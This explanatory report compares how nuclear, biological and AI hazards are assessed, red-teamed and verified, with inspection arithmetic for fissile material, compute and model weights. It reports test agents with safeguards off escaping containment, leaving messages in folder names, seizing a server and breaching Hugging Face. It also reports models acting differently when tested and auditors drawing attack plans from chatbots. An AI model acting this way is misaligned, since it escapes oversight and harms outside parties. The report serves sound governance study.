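People who assess biological threats have good records of natural outbreaks, but few of laboratory escapes and even fewer of attacks. They also have to consider attackers who, unlike a faulty pump, can choose when to strike and adapt to defences. For example, a terrorist who learns that a city has stockpiled a vaccine against one disease can choose another.

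In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security applied the engineers' trees to bioterrorism, assigning probabilities to what terrorists would choose to do. This was a very direct test of whether a method carries over from one hazard to another. Two years later, a committee of the National Research Council, which advised the American government on science, told the department not to base decisions on the results until it had corrected the method. One of the committee's main objections was that the trees treated intelligent opponents as if they acted by chance, so the method failed on a point where bioterrorism differs from the engineers' hazards.

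AI evaluators can collect far more data than people who study war, because they can run the same model thousands of times and change one condition at a time. After the July 2026 breach, OpenAI measured how often its models tried to compromise the computer systems around them. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. The figure is OpenAI's own, and it shows how much the result depends on the test conditions.

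AI evaluators have very little real harm to compare their results with, and a new model can make those results outdated within months. The laboratory trial with beginners gave reason to doubt that high test scores mean practical danger.

Some of the reactor engineers' habits would still have been useful at OpenAI. The company had given many test runs the same login to a shared server, and agents that found a way through the server posted it where others could read it. Runs that looked independent could therefore fail together, as the generators at Fukushima did. A reactor analyst would routinely look for such a shared weakness, but she probably would not have guessed that AI agents could leave each other messages in folder names.

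### Testing by simulated attack

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before an enemy does. AI developers do much of this work themselves, but they need help testing for nuclear weapons risks because the important knowledge is secret.

Anthropic has worked since April 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains America's nuclear weapons. The NNSA's staff began by trying to get Claude 3 Sonnet to reveal dangerous information. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed that no frontier model had been used in a top-secret environment before.

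Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports that, after a year of testing, the NNSA gave the company a list of signs that separate possible weapons work from questions about nuclear power, medicine or policy. The NNSA wrote the list at a level of secrecy that let Anthropic's staff read it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that labels conversations as worrying or harmless, tested it on hundreds of invented conversations, and revised it after the NNSA had checked the results. Because the conversations were invented, Anthropic did not have to show the government its users' chats.

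Only people with the NNSA's knowledge could have written that list. AI engineers could do most of the other work, and much the same work for nerve agents or viruses if they had a suitable list.

The method for judging the results also applies to other hazards. In the first tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying conversations, raised no false alarms and labelled 96.2% of all conversations correctly, which implies that nearly three-quarters of the test conversations were worrying. In real use, almost all conversations are harmless, so a false-alarm rate too small to show up in the test could still produce more false alarms than correct catches. Doctors have the same problem when they screen healthy people for a rare disease. Once in use, the classifier flagged some harmless conversations about news from the Middle East. Anthropic cleared them with a second tool, which reviews several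 flagged conversations together.

National AI institutes also combine general testers with outside specialists. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 (Edwards 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). Developers often give it models with their safeguards reduced or removed. It can get subject knowledge from the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national-security experts from several agencies. The British institute reported in 2024 that several models could answer more than 600 expert-written questions on chemistry and biology about as well as people with PhD-level training. Chemists and biologists had to write those questions, but the institute's staff could give and score the test in much the same way for either subject.

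Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, has applied the method in another field. It helped build a platform where power companies and others in the energy sector can attack AI models and compare how easily each one leaks information or is manipulated, according to FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*.

General testers can find a lot on their own. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had not stopped its investigators from developing detailed plans for terrorist attacks (Dille, *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*, 2026). An auditor can see whether a chatbot answers a dangerous question, but it takes a specialist to judge whether a biological or nuclear plan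 would work.

This favours a small permanent team of testers that borrows specialists for each hazard. National governments can already do this, but an international team would find it harder to borrow weapons experts, because they could not share much of what they know with colleagues from other countries.

Specialists may also bring their agencies' priorities. In June 2026, White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out a new executive order that gave security more weight in testing, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. By August, the National Security Agency had taken a key role in the government's new voluntary testing programme, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*.

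### Handling an emergency

The nuclear warning system grew out of the Soviet Union's delay in reporting the Chernobyl accident. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation on 28 April 1986, two days after the explosion, and the Soviet government announced the accident only that evening. Within months, states adopted a convention that obliges a country to notify others immediately if an accident might send dangerous radiation across a border. The IAEA's Incident and Emergency Centre, which takes calls at any hour, passes these warnings on and arranges help for countries that ask.

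The International Health Regulations give governments a 24-hour deadline for notifying the WHO of potential disease emergencies. The WHO can also ask a government to confirm press reports and rumours, and the government must give a first reply within 24 hours. If a notification involves the IAEA's area of work, the WHO must inform the IAEA at once, so the two emergency systems are already connected without a common institution.

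AI companies had no such system in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents are AI models that can carry out a series of actions with software tools. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could find and exploit software flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. It meant to keep the agents in a closed test environment, but they got onto the internet and searched Hugging Face for the test's answers. OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) give the main dates.

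| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert; staff on call traced it to the test and advised that it could continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of a server and shut it down; testing resumed on 7 July |
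| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing who was behind it; it had also told the police |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | Another alert led OpenAI to begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected the two cases and informed Hugging Face |
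| 21 July | OpenAI told the public |

As in 1986, those affected recognised the emergency first. Hugging Face noticed the attack through the AI it uses to sort security alerts. Its staff first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with commercial AI models, but the models' filters did not distinguish investigators from attackers and blocked the requests. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and finished in hours work that would usually take days.

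OpenAI informed Hugging Face about nine days after the break-in began. A legal deadline might not have made it act sooner, and it is doubtful that one applied. LawAI called it "far from clear" that the breach triggered the reporting laws of California, New York or Illinois. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, reports that the incident fell outside California's rules. Küsters points out in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the EU's AI Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market.

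Even a law that did apply could have been too slow. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if it threatens death or serious injury, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. If OpenAI had counted 15 days from 27 June, its report would have been due on 12 July, during the attack. If it had counted from 20 July, the deadline would have been 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the incident. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers allows 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

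The more serious delay came before anyone at OpenAI understood what was happening. The staff on call in June had seen the message board, but the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand its significance in early July. OpenAI now thinks that recognising this kind of behaviour can require people from its security, safety and alignment teams (alignment is the work of making models behave as intended). A duty officer from the IAEA or the WHO would probably not have understood the June alert any better. But the officer could have contributed a procedure like the one OpenAI is now writing, which sets out when a test must stop and who has the authority to stop it.

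An outside incident desk might have helped after 16 July. By the time the companies compared findings, Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server and an outside account that OpenAI had also traced. If Hugging Face already had these clues on the 16th, a desk that passed them to AI developers could have connected the two companies' findings up to four days earlier. That would have been too late to protect Hugging Face, but it might have prevented agents from getting into part of OpenAI's own cloud systems on 19 July and reading 956 stored secrets.

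The desk would have to work much faster than its nuclear and health counterparts. On 19 July the monitoring tool raised its alert at 12:03 UTC, agents were reading the stored secrets by 14:43, and OpenAI's staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. A 24-hour deadline can help contain an outbreak that spreads over days, but in an attack like this one it would mainly help other companies check their own systems.

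Investigators also need independence to learn from an incident. OpenAI invited METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, to analyse the breach, but asked them to look only at 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The missed alert in June fell outside that period. In September, the UN's AI panel considered the breach and warned that eventually stopping the attack did not prove that people can reliably control such agents, according to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*.

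One nuclear practice looks worth copying. Countries share reports of smaller events at reactors through a system run by the IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, so that others can learn from them before a disaster. AI companies may have many incidents to report. When California sued OpenAI in November, the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI answered that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. If other laboratories do have the same problem, that is a good reason to share reports. OpenAI has itself asked California to require monitoring for serious incidents while models are still in training or testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

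### Hazards with no adversary

Much of the expertise in extreme risk does not apply to asteroids and volcanoes, so it is not fully general. Astronomers can calculate many asteroids' orbits decades ahead, and craters show roughly how often large ones have hit the Earth. Volcanologists have a geological record of past eruptions. Neither group has to worry about deception or has an attacker for a red team to imitate, although both can rehearse issuing a warning.

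Emergency response also matters less for large asteroids and supereruptions. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues put *g* close to 1 for a large asteroid because people can do little after it hits to keep the damage from becoming global. They would spend the money on finding and deflecting asteroids beforehand, and on securing food supplies. Nobody knows how to prevent a supereruption, so the main options are preparation and resilience.

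Food planning is the clearest case of expertise that carries over. A large asteroid, a supereruption and a nuclear war could all put enough dust or soot into the air to dim the sun and ruin harvests around the world. Crops failed in Europe and North America in the summer of 1816, the year after the Tambora volcano erupted. People who know how to feed a population through such a year can apply that knowledge after any of these disasters. It would help less in a pandemic, when farms may lack workers rather than sunlight, and perhaps not at all against an AI system that pursued the survivors.

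*Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), a survey for the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council, used responses from 254 experts to pick out 10 of 302 known hazards that could grow into a global catastrophe, including pandemics, nuclear winter, armed conflict and volcanic gases. It lists traits that such hazards share, such as global reach and the power to overwhelm normal emergency services. The list also includes self-propagating growth and technological origins, which do not fit volcanic gases, so governments should not expect one plan to suit all ten.

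AI was not among the 302 hazards. Stauffer and colleagues treated it, like climate change, as a process that can create or worsen other hazards. On that view, the WHO and the IAEA each need their own AI specialists, whether or not AI has a separate agency.

The skills that carry over best are procedures, such as breaking an unfamiliar accident into parts, looking for weaknesses that several safeguards share, designing a fair test, deciding in advance who can stop it, and planning for failed harvests. But people need years of work on a particular hazard to learn which questions are dangerous, what early signs look like and how an opponent will adapt. A merged institution would still need its own nuclear physicists, microbiologists and AI engineers, so it would save few specialist posts. Separate bodies could spread the procedures through joint exercises, staff exchanges and a shared team of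 testers.

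## What an inspector would have to verify: fissile material, biology, computing power and model weights

Verification takes about two-fifths of the regular budget at both the IAEA and the OPCW, so states might hope to save more by sharing inspectors than by sharing analysts. Whether they would save more depends on what the inspectors would be looking for. The job can be described for any hazard by what an inspector measures, what signature a violation leaves, and how much warning its discovery gives.

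Many writers on AI look to nuclear history for lessons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 such works. Training an AI model takes a great deal of machinery, which inspectors can count. Critics of the nuclear comparison object that AI is digital and hard to detect, and this is true of a finished model.

### Weighing nuclear material

Nuclear inspectors mostly measure weight. Their unit, the significant quantity, is roughly the amount of material from which a state might make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The IAEA sets it at 8 kg for plutonium and at 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235. The agency's 2001 and 2022 glossaries give the same figures because the physics of a bomb has not changed.

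Material accountancy, the core of safeguards, resembles stocktaking in a warehouse:

1. The state gives the IAEA the design of each plant, and they agree on areas within it where they can measure everything that enters, leaves or stays.
2. The operator records each delivery and shipment, and the state reports them to the agency.
3. At intervals, usually of about a year, the operator measures everything in the area. Inspectors check a sample of the measurements.
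4. Inspectors compare the stock with the books.

The difference is called "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

MUF = (*B* + *X* − *Y*) − *E*,

where *B* is the stock at the beginning, *X* everything added, *Y* everything removed and *E* the stock at the end. If a plant starts with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg and ships 90 kg, it should have 210 kg. If the operator finds only 204 kg, then 6 kg is unaccounted for.

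At a reactor, where the plutonium is inside numbered fuel assemblies, the difference between the recorded and physical inventories should be zero. At a plant that handles powders and liquids, small measurement errors almost always produce some difference. The IAEA expects a standard error of about 1% at a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used fuel. For a large commercial plant that separates 8,000 kg a year, that is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

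If inspectors want a 90% chance of noticing that 8 kg is missing and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm, the standard error has to be below about 2.7 kg. With an error of 1%, the plant could then process only about 270 kg between stocktakes. Larger plants need more frequent stocktakes. Accounting works better for fissile material than in the other fields, but inspectors still also use seals and cameras to detect anyone moving it.

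Inspectors can check a random sample of containers instead of measuring every one. If a state secretly emptied four containers in a store of 100, each holding 2 kg, it would have taken one significant quantity. Inspectors who checked 44 containers at random would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one of the four.

The warning time depends on how close the material is to a usable form. The IAEA estimates that a state with everything else prepared would need 7 to 10 days to turn plutonium metal into bomb components, 1 to 3 months for plutonium in used fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. Its 2001 glossary explains that the standard detection goals are based on these times: one month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium largely free of radioactive fission products, such as plutonium separated from used fuel; three months for the same materials in used fuel; and a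 year for material that needs further enrichment or a reactor. The one-month goal is longer than the 7 to 10 days needed to convert metal, so a fully prepared state could have its components ready before the inspectors' next check.

In June 2025 Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors. According to the agency's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, which is about ten significant quantities. By 12 November, inspectors had returned to some undamaged sites but to none of the bombed ones. They had gone five months without checking material that they aim to check every month. The agency said it had lost "continuity of knowledge", meaning that it could no longer connect its last measurements to what was there now. Its accounting method was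 still sound, but inspectors could not apply it without access, and AI inspectors would depend on access just as much.

Accounting also covers only what a state declares. After the IAEA discovered undeclared nuclear activities in some states in the early 1990s, it drew up the Additional Protocol of 1997, an optional agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. Inspectors now try to establish whether a state's declaration is complete as well as correct. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 field verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

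### Why the same accounts would not work for biology

Biology has no equivalent of the 8 kg threshold, because a tiny sample can be grown into any quantity. With enough food, a bacterium that divides every half-hour has more than a million descendants after ten hours. A technician could take a speck from a freezer without visibly changing the recorded stock, then grow a large amount elsewhere, so an inspector learns very little from a stocktake.

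Inspectors cannot learn much from the equipment either. A fermenter, the tank in which cells grow, can serve a vaccine company or a weapons programme, and staff can sterilise it within hours. A laboratory test can identify the organism inside but not what its owner intends to do with it. The BWC allows dangerous agents in types and quantities that have a peaceful justification, so an inspector has to judge what they are for. Inspectors may also have very little warning, since a state with a legal vaccine plant could switch to making weapons within weeks.

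*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme. The case shows that a very large programme can leave few signs that outsiders recognise. It does not prove that inspectors would have missed the programme, because nobody had the right to inspect Soviet laboratories.

In 1991 the parties to the BWC set up a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to examine possible verification measures from a scientific and technical standpoint. The group met four times in Geneva between March 1992 and September 1993 and agreed its report by consensus, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS 1993).

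The experts considered 21 measures. Some, such as declarations, satellite images and reviews of scientific publications, don't require a visit. Others send inspectors to the site to look around, interview staff, audit records or take samples. For each measure, the experts asked whether it could distinguish banned from permitted work, what it would require, and how it would affect research and commercial secrets.

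The Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts (1993), known as VEREX, found that no single measure could conclusively distinguish banned from permitted work. But the experts thought some measures would strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention by making states' activities more transparent, and that combinations could be more useful than single measures. VEREX thus found that inspectors could raise or lower confidence in a state's behaviour. This is a weaker result than accounting for a state's fissile material, but it is not a finding that biological verification is impossible.

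VEREX had dealt only with the science. The BWC Special Conference's *Non-Paper of the Chairman of the Committee of the Whole* (1994) noted that governments now had their first opportunity to add political considerations. Governments then gave negotiators a mandate, quoted in Dando and Whitby (2025), that called for measures that were reliable and covered all relevant facilities and activities, but were also cost-effective, non-discriminatory and as unintrusive as possible. More reliable checks usually cost more and are more intrusive. The negotiations collapsed in 2001.

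Gene sequencing has made it much easier to identify an organism since then, but the purpose of working with it remains hard to prove. *Verifying the BWC* (2023), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, accepts that evidence of a violation will often fall far short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. Governments would have to make a political judgement from inspection data and other sources, including their own intelligence. Under the mandate reproduced in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), the group now negotiating must adopt its report by consensus, so one party can still block a new attempt.

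### The size of a training run and the size of a model

AI developers measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform. The total is usually called compute. Consider a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose that they average 40% of their top speed. One hundred days contain 8.64 million seconds. The developer therefore needs

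5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 145,000 chips.

If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of networking and cooling, the run needs about 200 megawatts, roughly as much as 160,000 American homes use. The developer must buy the chips, put up buildings and arrange a power supply. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that satellites can photograph the construction and that infrared imaging can detect the heat of an undeclared data centre. Outsiders could have a year or more of warning during construction, and another 100 days during training.

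Smaller training runs are much less conspicuous. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, took about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP and used around 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, according to figures Ansari collects. That averages 150 kilowatts, which would not stand out in an ordinary office district.

Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, and anyone with a copy can run it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. That fits on a portable drive, and someone with a connection of 10 gigabits per second could send it abroad in less than half an hour. The original would still be there, so a stocktake would show nothing missing. The copy could run on about 30 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which is too few to detect by satellite.

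Ansari reports that the size of the largest models may make theft somewhat easier to detect, because a company can watch for unusually large transfers. This monitoring is much less useful to an international inspector if the company or its government is secretly copying the model.

Under START I, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, inspectors kept a permanent watch at the gates of certain factories. According to Wasil and colleagues, they could examine every vehicle and container large enough to hold an item that the treaty limited. To catch model weights leaving a data centre, an inspector would have to search people's pockets for storage devices and read encrypted network traffic.

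Inspectors would therefore face two different problems with AI. Chips are like nuclear material because they are scarce, physical and countable. Model weights are more like bacteria, since anyone with one copy can make as many more as they want. An agency that could account for every chip in the world would still not know who had copies of a model.

### Which methods are ready

Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, sorted 20 proposed methods for controlling AI hardware by how ready they were in April 2026. The ratings are based on one person's reading of published work, and chip companies or intelligence agencies may be further ahead in secret. The ratings are still useful because proposals for an AI treaty often mix working methods with ones that nobody has built. Eight of the 20 methods are directly relevant to an inspector's work.

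| Method | What it could tell an inspector | Ansari's rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site inspection | Whether the declared chips are there | Usable now | Needs many inspectors and can't monitor continuously |
| Power monitoring | Roughly how much computing a site does | Usable now for coarse estimates | Can't tell AI from other heavy computing |
| Workload classification | Whether chips are training an AI model | Usable now if the operator cooperates | Little evidence on deliberate disguise |
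| Chip registry | Who owns each advanced chip | Near term | Chips already sold may be hard to trace |
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Near term, with software | Weaker if the owner tampers with the chip |
| On-chip metering | How many operations a chip has performed | Needs research | No working prototype |
| Secure areas on chips | Whether a job met agreed rules | Needs research | Not yet suited to very large clusters |
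| Replaying training records | Whether a declared run happened as described | Needs research | Not provably secure |

A chip registry would work like nuclear accountancy, with an entry for each chip from the factory to the scrapyard. It should work better in one respect, because chips are separate items, like fuel assemblies, and the books should therefore balance exactly. Chips also come from few places, since fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make logic chips below the 14-nanometre class in 2023. But chips are not radioactive, so customs officers cannot find smuggled ones with a radiation detector.

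Inspectors could also check chips at random, using the same statistics as for plutonium containers. If a developer had secretly replaced 1% of its 145,000 chips with dummies, inspectors would need to test only about 230 for a 90% chance of finding at least one dummy.

To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a message that only that chip can answer, using its secret key, and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second puts the chip within 150 km of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years, which is very cheap by the standards of arms control. However, an owner who could extract the chip's key might use it to answer from somewhere else.

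On-site inspectors could count the chips and read the electricity meter, but they couldn't see what the chips were calculating, so a developer training an AI might claim to be modelling the climate. In tests under cooperative conditions, software has identified AI training from patterns of power use, network traffic and chip activity with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. The case that matters for a treaty is an operator trying to make training look like something else, and nobody has systematically tested the software against that.

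Inspectors could try to solve this problem by replaying parts of the training. The developer saves the model's weights at regular intervals and records the data it used between them. An inspector then repeats the training for a random sample of intervals and checks whether the resulting weights match the saved ones. Suppose a run has 10,000 intervals and the developer falsified the records for 1% of them. About 230 checks would again give inspectors a 90% chance of catching the falsification, but they would have to repeat 2.3% of the run. That would take about 3,300 chips 100 days, so the inspectorate would need its own large computer or one that both sides trusted.

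A perfect record of one run would also not rule out another, undeclared run. Inspectors would need the chip accounts too, to show that no large group of chips was free to do other work. The same problem, that declarations can be correct but incomplete, led the IAEA to the Additional Protocol.

On-chip metering would close more of the gap by counting operations inside the chip. Nvidia's H100 chip already has counters, but they are meant for debugging, and the owner can access them through the chip's basic software. A treaty would need counters that the owner could not alter without detection. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop such hardware and another 4 years before enough of it was in use. If work began at the end of 2026, enough would be in use by roughly 2032 to 2034.

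These chips would not have to be tamper-proof. A government laboratory could cut open and alter a few of them, but doing this to thousands would be very expensive, and inspectors might find the damage. Ansari compares this with the IAEA's approach, which relies on making interference detectable. A hidden flaw added at the factory would be more dangerous because it would affect every chip in the batch.

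Ansari's main conclusion is that the methods an international treaty would need most are generally the least ready, with the important exception of site inspection. With site visits, power records and a registry, an inspectorate founded now could learn a good deal about how much computing power existed and where, but it could not yet prove what an uncooperative owner had used it for.

### How better algorithms move the threshold

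A count of operations is useful only if it indicates how dangerous a model is. The EU's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP pose systemic risk and places extra duties on their developers. But researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute.

Suppose these improvements halve the compute needed for a given level of ability every eight months. After two years, a developer could match the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP model with about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 18,000 chips for 100 days. After four years, the developer would need about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 2,300 chips for 100 days. That run would be below the EU's threshold and much harder to detect from outside, although the model would be just as capable.

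Leading developers keep using more compute, and some researchers want the EU to raise its threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP. A regulator has to keep raising the threshold to cover only the most advanced models, but has to keep lowering it to cover every model above a fixed level of danger, because the same capabilities come to require less compute. Nuclear inspectors have never faced this choice, because no technical advance has allowed 8 kg of plutonium to replace 800 kg.

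Developers can also get round a fixed threshold. Ansari lists several ways:

- A developer can train a large model, never release it, and use its answers to train a smaller one that stays under the limit.
- It can improve an existing model with further training, which typically takes less than 1% of the original compute.
- It can let a model do more computing when it answers a question, which does not count as training.
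- It can divide a run among several cloud companies, so that each sees only a small part.

Splitting a training run between distant sites used to be impractical because chips had to exchange data constantly. Start-ups have now trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. In one run, the sites synchronised only once every 38 minutes. These models are a hundredth the size of the one in the example, and it is unclear whether the method can keep up with the largest data centres. If it can, inspectors will lose much of the visibility that makes compute attractive to monitor.

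In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) want governments to be able to halt large training runs, and they defend compute thresholds despite these problems. They argue that compute is an objective number and that a regulator can act on it before a dangerous model exists. Tests of the finished model come later and may miss dangers that nobody thought to look for. They would have experts revise the threshold regularly, using broad capability tests to see when developers could produce the same abilities with less compute.

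This is a reasonable defence of compute as an early alarm. But it also means that someone has to test what models can do to keep the threshold up to date, so an inspectorate couldn't replace testing with counting chips.

### Whether the inspector must match the developer

An inspector can weigh plutonium without knowing how to design a bomb. Checking what an AI model can do may require much more of the inspector. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, starts from the principle that overseers must be able to evaluate independently what they oversee. Applied to an international inspectorate, the argument runs as follows:

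1. A rule against dangerous abilities requires someone to find out what abilities a model has.
2. When testers fail to get a model to do something, either it can't or they didn't find the right method.
3. To tell these apart, testers need about as much skill, computing power and knowledge of the model as the developer.
4. An international inspectorate is unlikely to have them.

A modestly skilled inspector can sometimes prove that an AI model is dangerous but can rarely prove that it is safe. Government auditors showed that the safeguards on four well-known chatbots had failed by getting plans for terrorist attacks from them, and they didn't need to match the companies' engineers to do it. If the auditors had got no plans, that would have been weak evidence that the safeguards worked.

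Rost adds that recent models can detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour. In that case, even full access to the weights and training records would not show an inspector what a model can do, since nobody can yet read a model's abilities directly from its weights. Nuclear material does not pose this difficulty, because inspection does not change the mass of plutonium. OpenAI found that its models' rate of attempted break-ins depended heavily on the test conditions. Whatever the reason for the change, this also suggests that a model's behaviour in a test may not match its behaviour elsewhere.

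Rost's evidence that this problem is already weakening oversight is limited. The paper compares six arrangements, from sentencing software in American courts to AI companies' voluntary commitments, and one analyst made all the ratings. The most capable systems tend to have the newest and weakest institutions, so Rost acknowledges that the comparison cannot show whether the trouble comes from the systems' capability or from their new and weak institutions. But the argument about testing doesn't depend on those ratings.

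The best objection is to the third premise. An inspector could leave most of the testing to the developer, which would have to submit its tests, methods and full results. The inspector would then look for mistakes, repeat some tests and try a few new ones. Checking this work would probably be easier than doing it, just as checking a proof is usually easier than finding one. Nuclear inspectors also start from the operator's own measurements and verify a sample.

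Access can also make up for some of the skills inspectors lack. A developer could be required to lend them its engineers and computers and to supply versions of the model without safeguards. It could also let them train the model further on a suspicious task, which can reveal abilities that don't show up in ordinary questioning. The American institute already receives models with reduced safeguards under voluntary agreements.

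The reply works well for developers that are careless or make honest mistakes, but less well for one that lies, since the inspectors would then depend on the help of the people they were investigating. It also does little about an ability that neither side has thought to test. An international inspectorate could therefore audit a developer's safety case with fewer experts than the developer has, but it should not certify that a model is safe. So a treaty might sensibly limit things that inspectors can count, such as chips and declared training runs, and use tests of ability as supporting evidence.

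### What one inspectorate could share

Inspectors of nuclear material and of AI chips could share quite a lot, because both need item registers, random sampling, tamper-evident seals, satellite images and an understanding of how factories ship their products. A common unit could provide the statistics and image analysis for both without a common treaty or governing board. They would need different measuring instruments and mostly different people to use them.

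Biological inspectors could use the same sampling experts and rules for giving notice, interviewing staff and keeping evidence secure, but they would gain little from the registers. This weakens the case for one inspectorate for AI and biology. The main problem the two fields share is that of things that copy themselves or that anyone can copy, and neither field has an inspection method for it that the other could use.

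| | Nuclear material | Biological agents | Chips and training runs | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What an inspector measures | Weight and enrichment | Identity of organisms, equipment, records | Number of chips, power use, operations | Identity of known copies; results of ability tests |
| Signature of a violation | Missing material, radiation, large plants | Little that differs from legal work | Large buildings, heat, power demand | Almost none |
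| Likely warning | Days to a year, depending on the material | Possibly weeks or less | Months or more for the largest runs | Possibly none |
| Main way to cheat | Hide an undeclared plant, or take small amounts within the measurement error | Use a legal laboratory as cover | Disguise or divide the work, or use more efficient methods | Make a secret copy |
| What one inspectorate could share | Sampling statistics, seals, satellite images, item registers | Sampling statistics, interview and evidence procedures | Sampling statistics, seals, satellite images, item registers | Evidence procedures; little else |

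## AI as a shared tool for inspection and disease surveillance

Nuclear inspectors, seismologists and epidemiologists all collect more data than they have time to read, and AI can sort much of it for them. Supporters of a joint institution can therefore argue that one body should run this technology because it helps monitor every hazard.

This argument confuses the idea that AI is a hazard governments should control with the idea that AI is a tool that can help them control other hazards. A government can accept either idea without the other. In September 2025 Donald Trump offered the UN General Assembly an American-led AI system to check compliance with the BWC. A year later he told the same assembly that the United States would not join global regulation of AI, which he called a "globalist scheme", according to The Standard's *Trump beats 'America first' drum at UN as allies tread carefully*.

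If AI proves useful to several inspectorates, they have a reason to share a technical service, such as a team that buys, tests and maintains the software, but not to take charge of AI companies. The nuclear test-ban organisation, for example, sends its data by satellite, but that doesn't mean it should regulate satellites.

### Cameras, seismic signals and news reports

The IAEA uses cameras to monitor places such as the ponds where reactors store used fuel. The cameras take pictures at intervals, and inspectors later check the pictures to see whether anything large enough to hold fuel has moved. Nearly all the pictures show an empty hall or routine work. Simple software flags any change in a chosen part of the picture, so a passing worker or a change in the light can trigger it. Machine-learning software trained on labelled pictures can look for relevant objects, such as transport casks.

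Training this software is difficult because the agency keeps its surveillance pictures confidential and hardly any of them would show a theft. Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, has made computer-generated pictures of uranium containers for training. Tests on artificial or staged pictures can compare programs, but they do not measure a program's error rate in a working plant.

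The IAEA also buys commercial satellite images. Software can compare two images of the same site and mark a new roof, road or excavation, but an analyst still has to work out what it is for. In both cases AI mainly saves inspectors time and does not give them access to new places. After Iran had 27 of the agency's cameras removed in June 2022, there were no new images from them for software to review.

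The organisation for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has better evidence that AI helps. The treaty is not yet in force, but the organisation already runs more than 300 stations that monitor for explosions underground, in the oceans and in the air, or sample the air for radioactive material. Its software must identify which signals at distant stations came from the same event, and human analysts then correct the resulting list of events.

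Nimar Arora, Stuart Russell and Erik Sudderth developed a program called NET-VISA to do this matching better. It uses Bayes' theorem:

P(events | signals) ∝ P(signals | events) × P(events).

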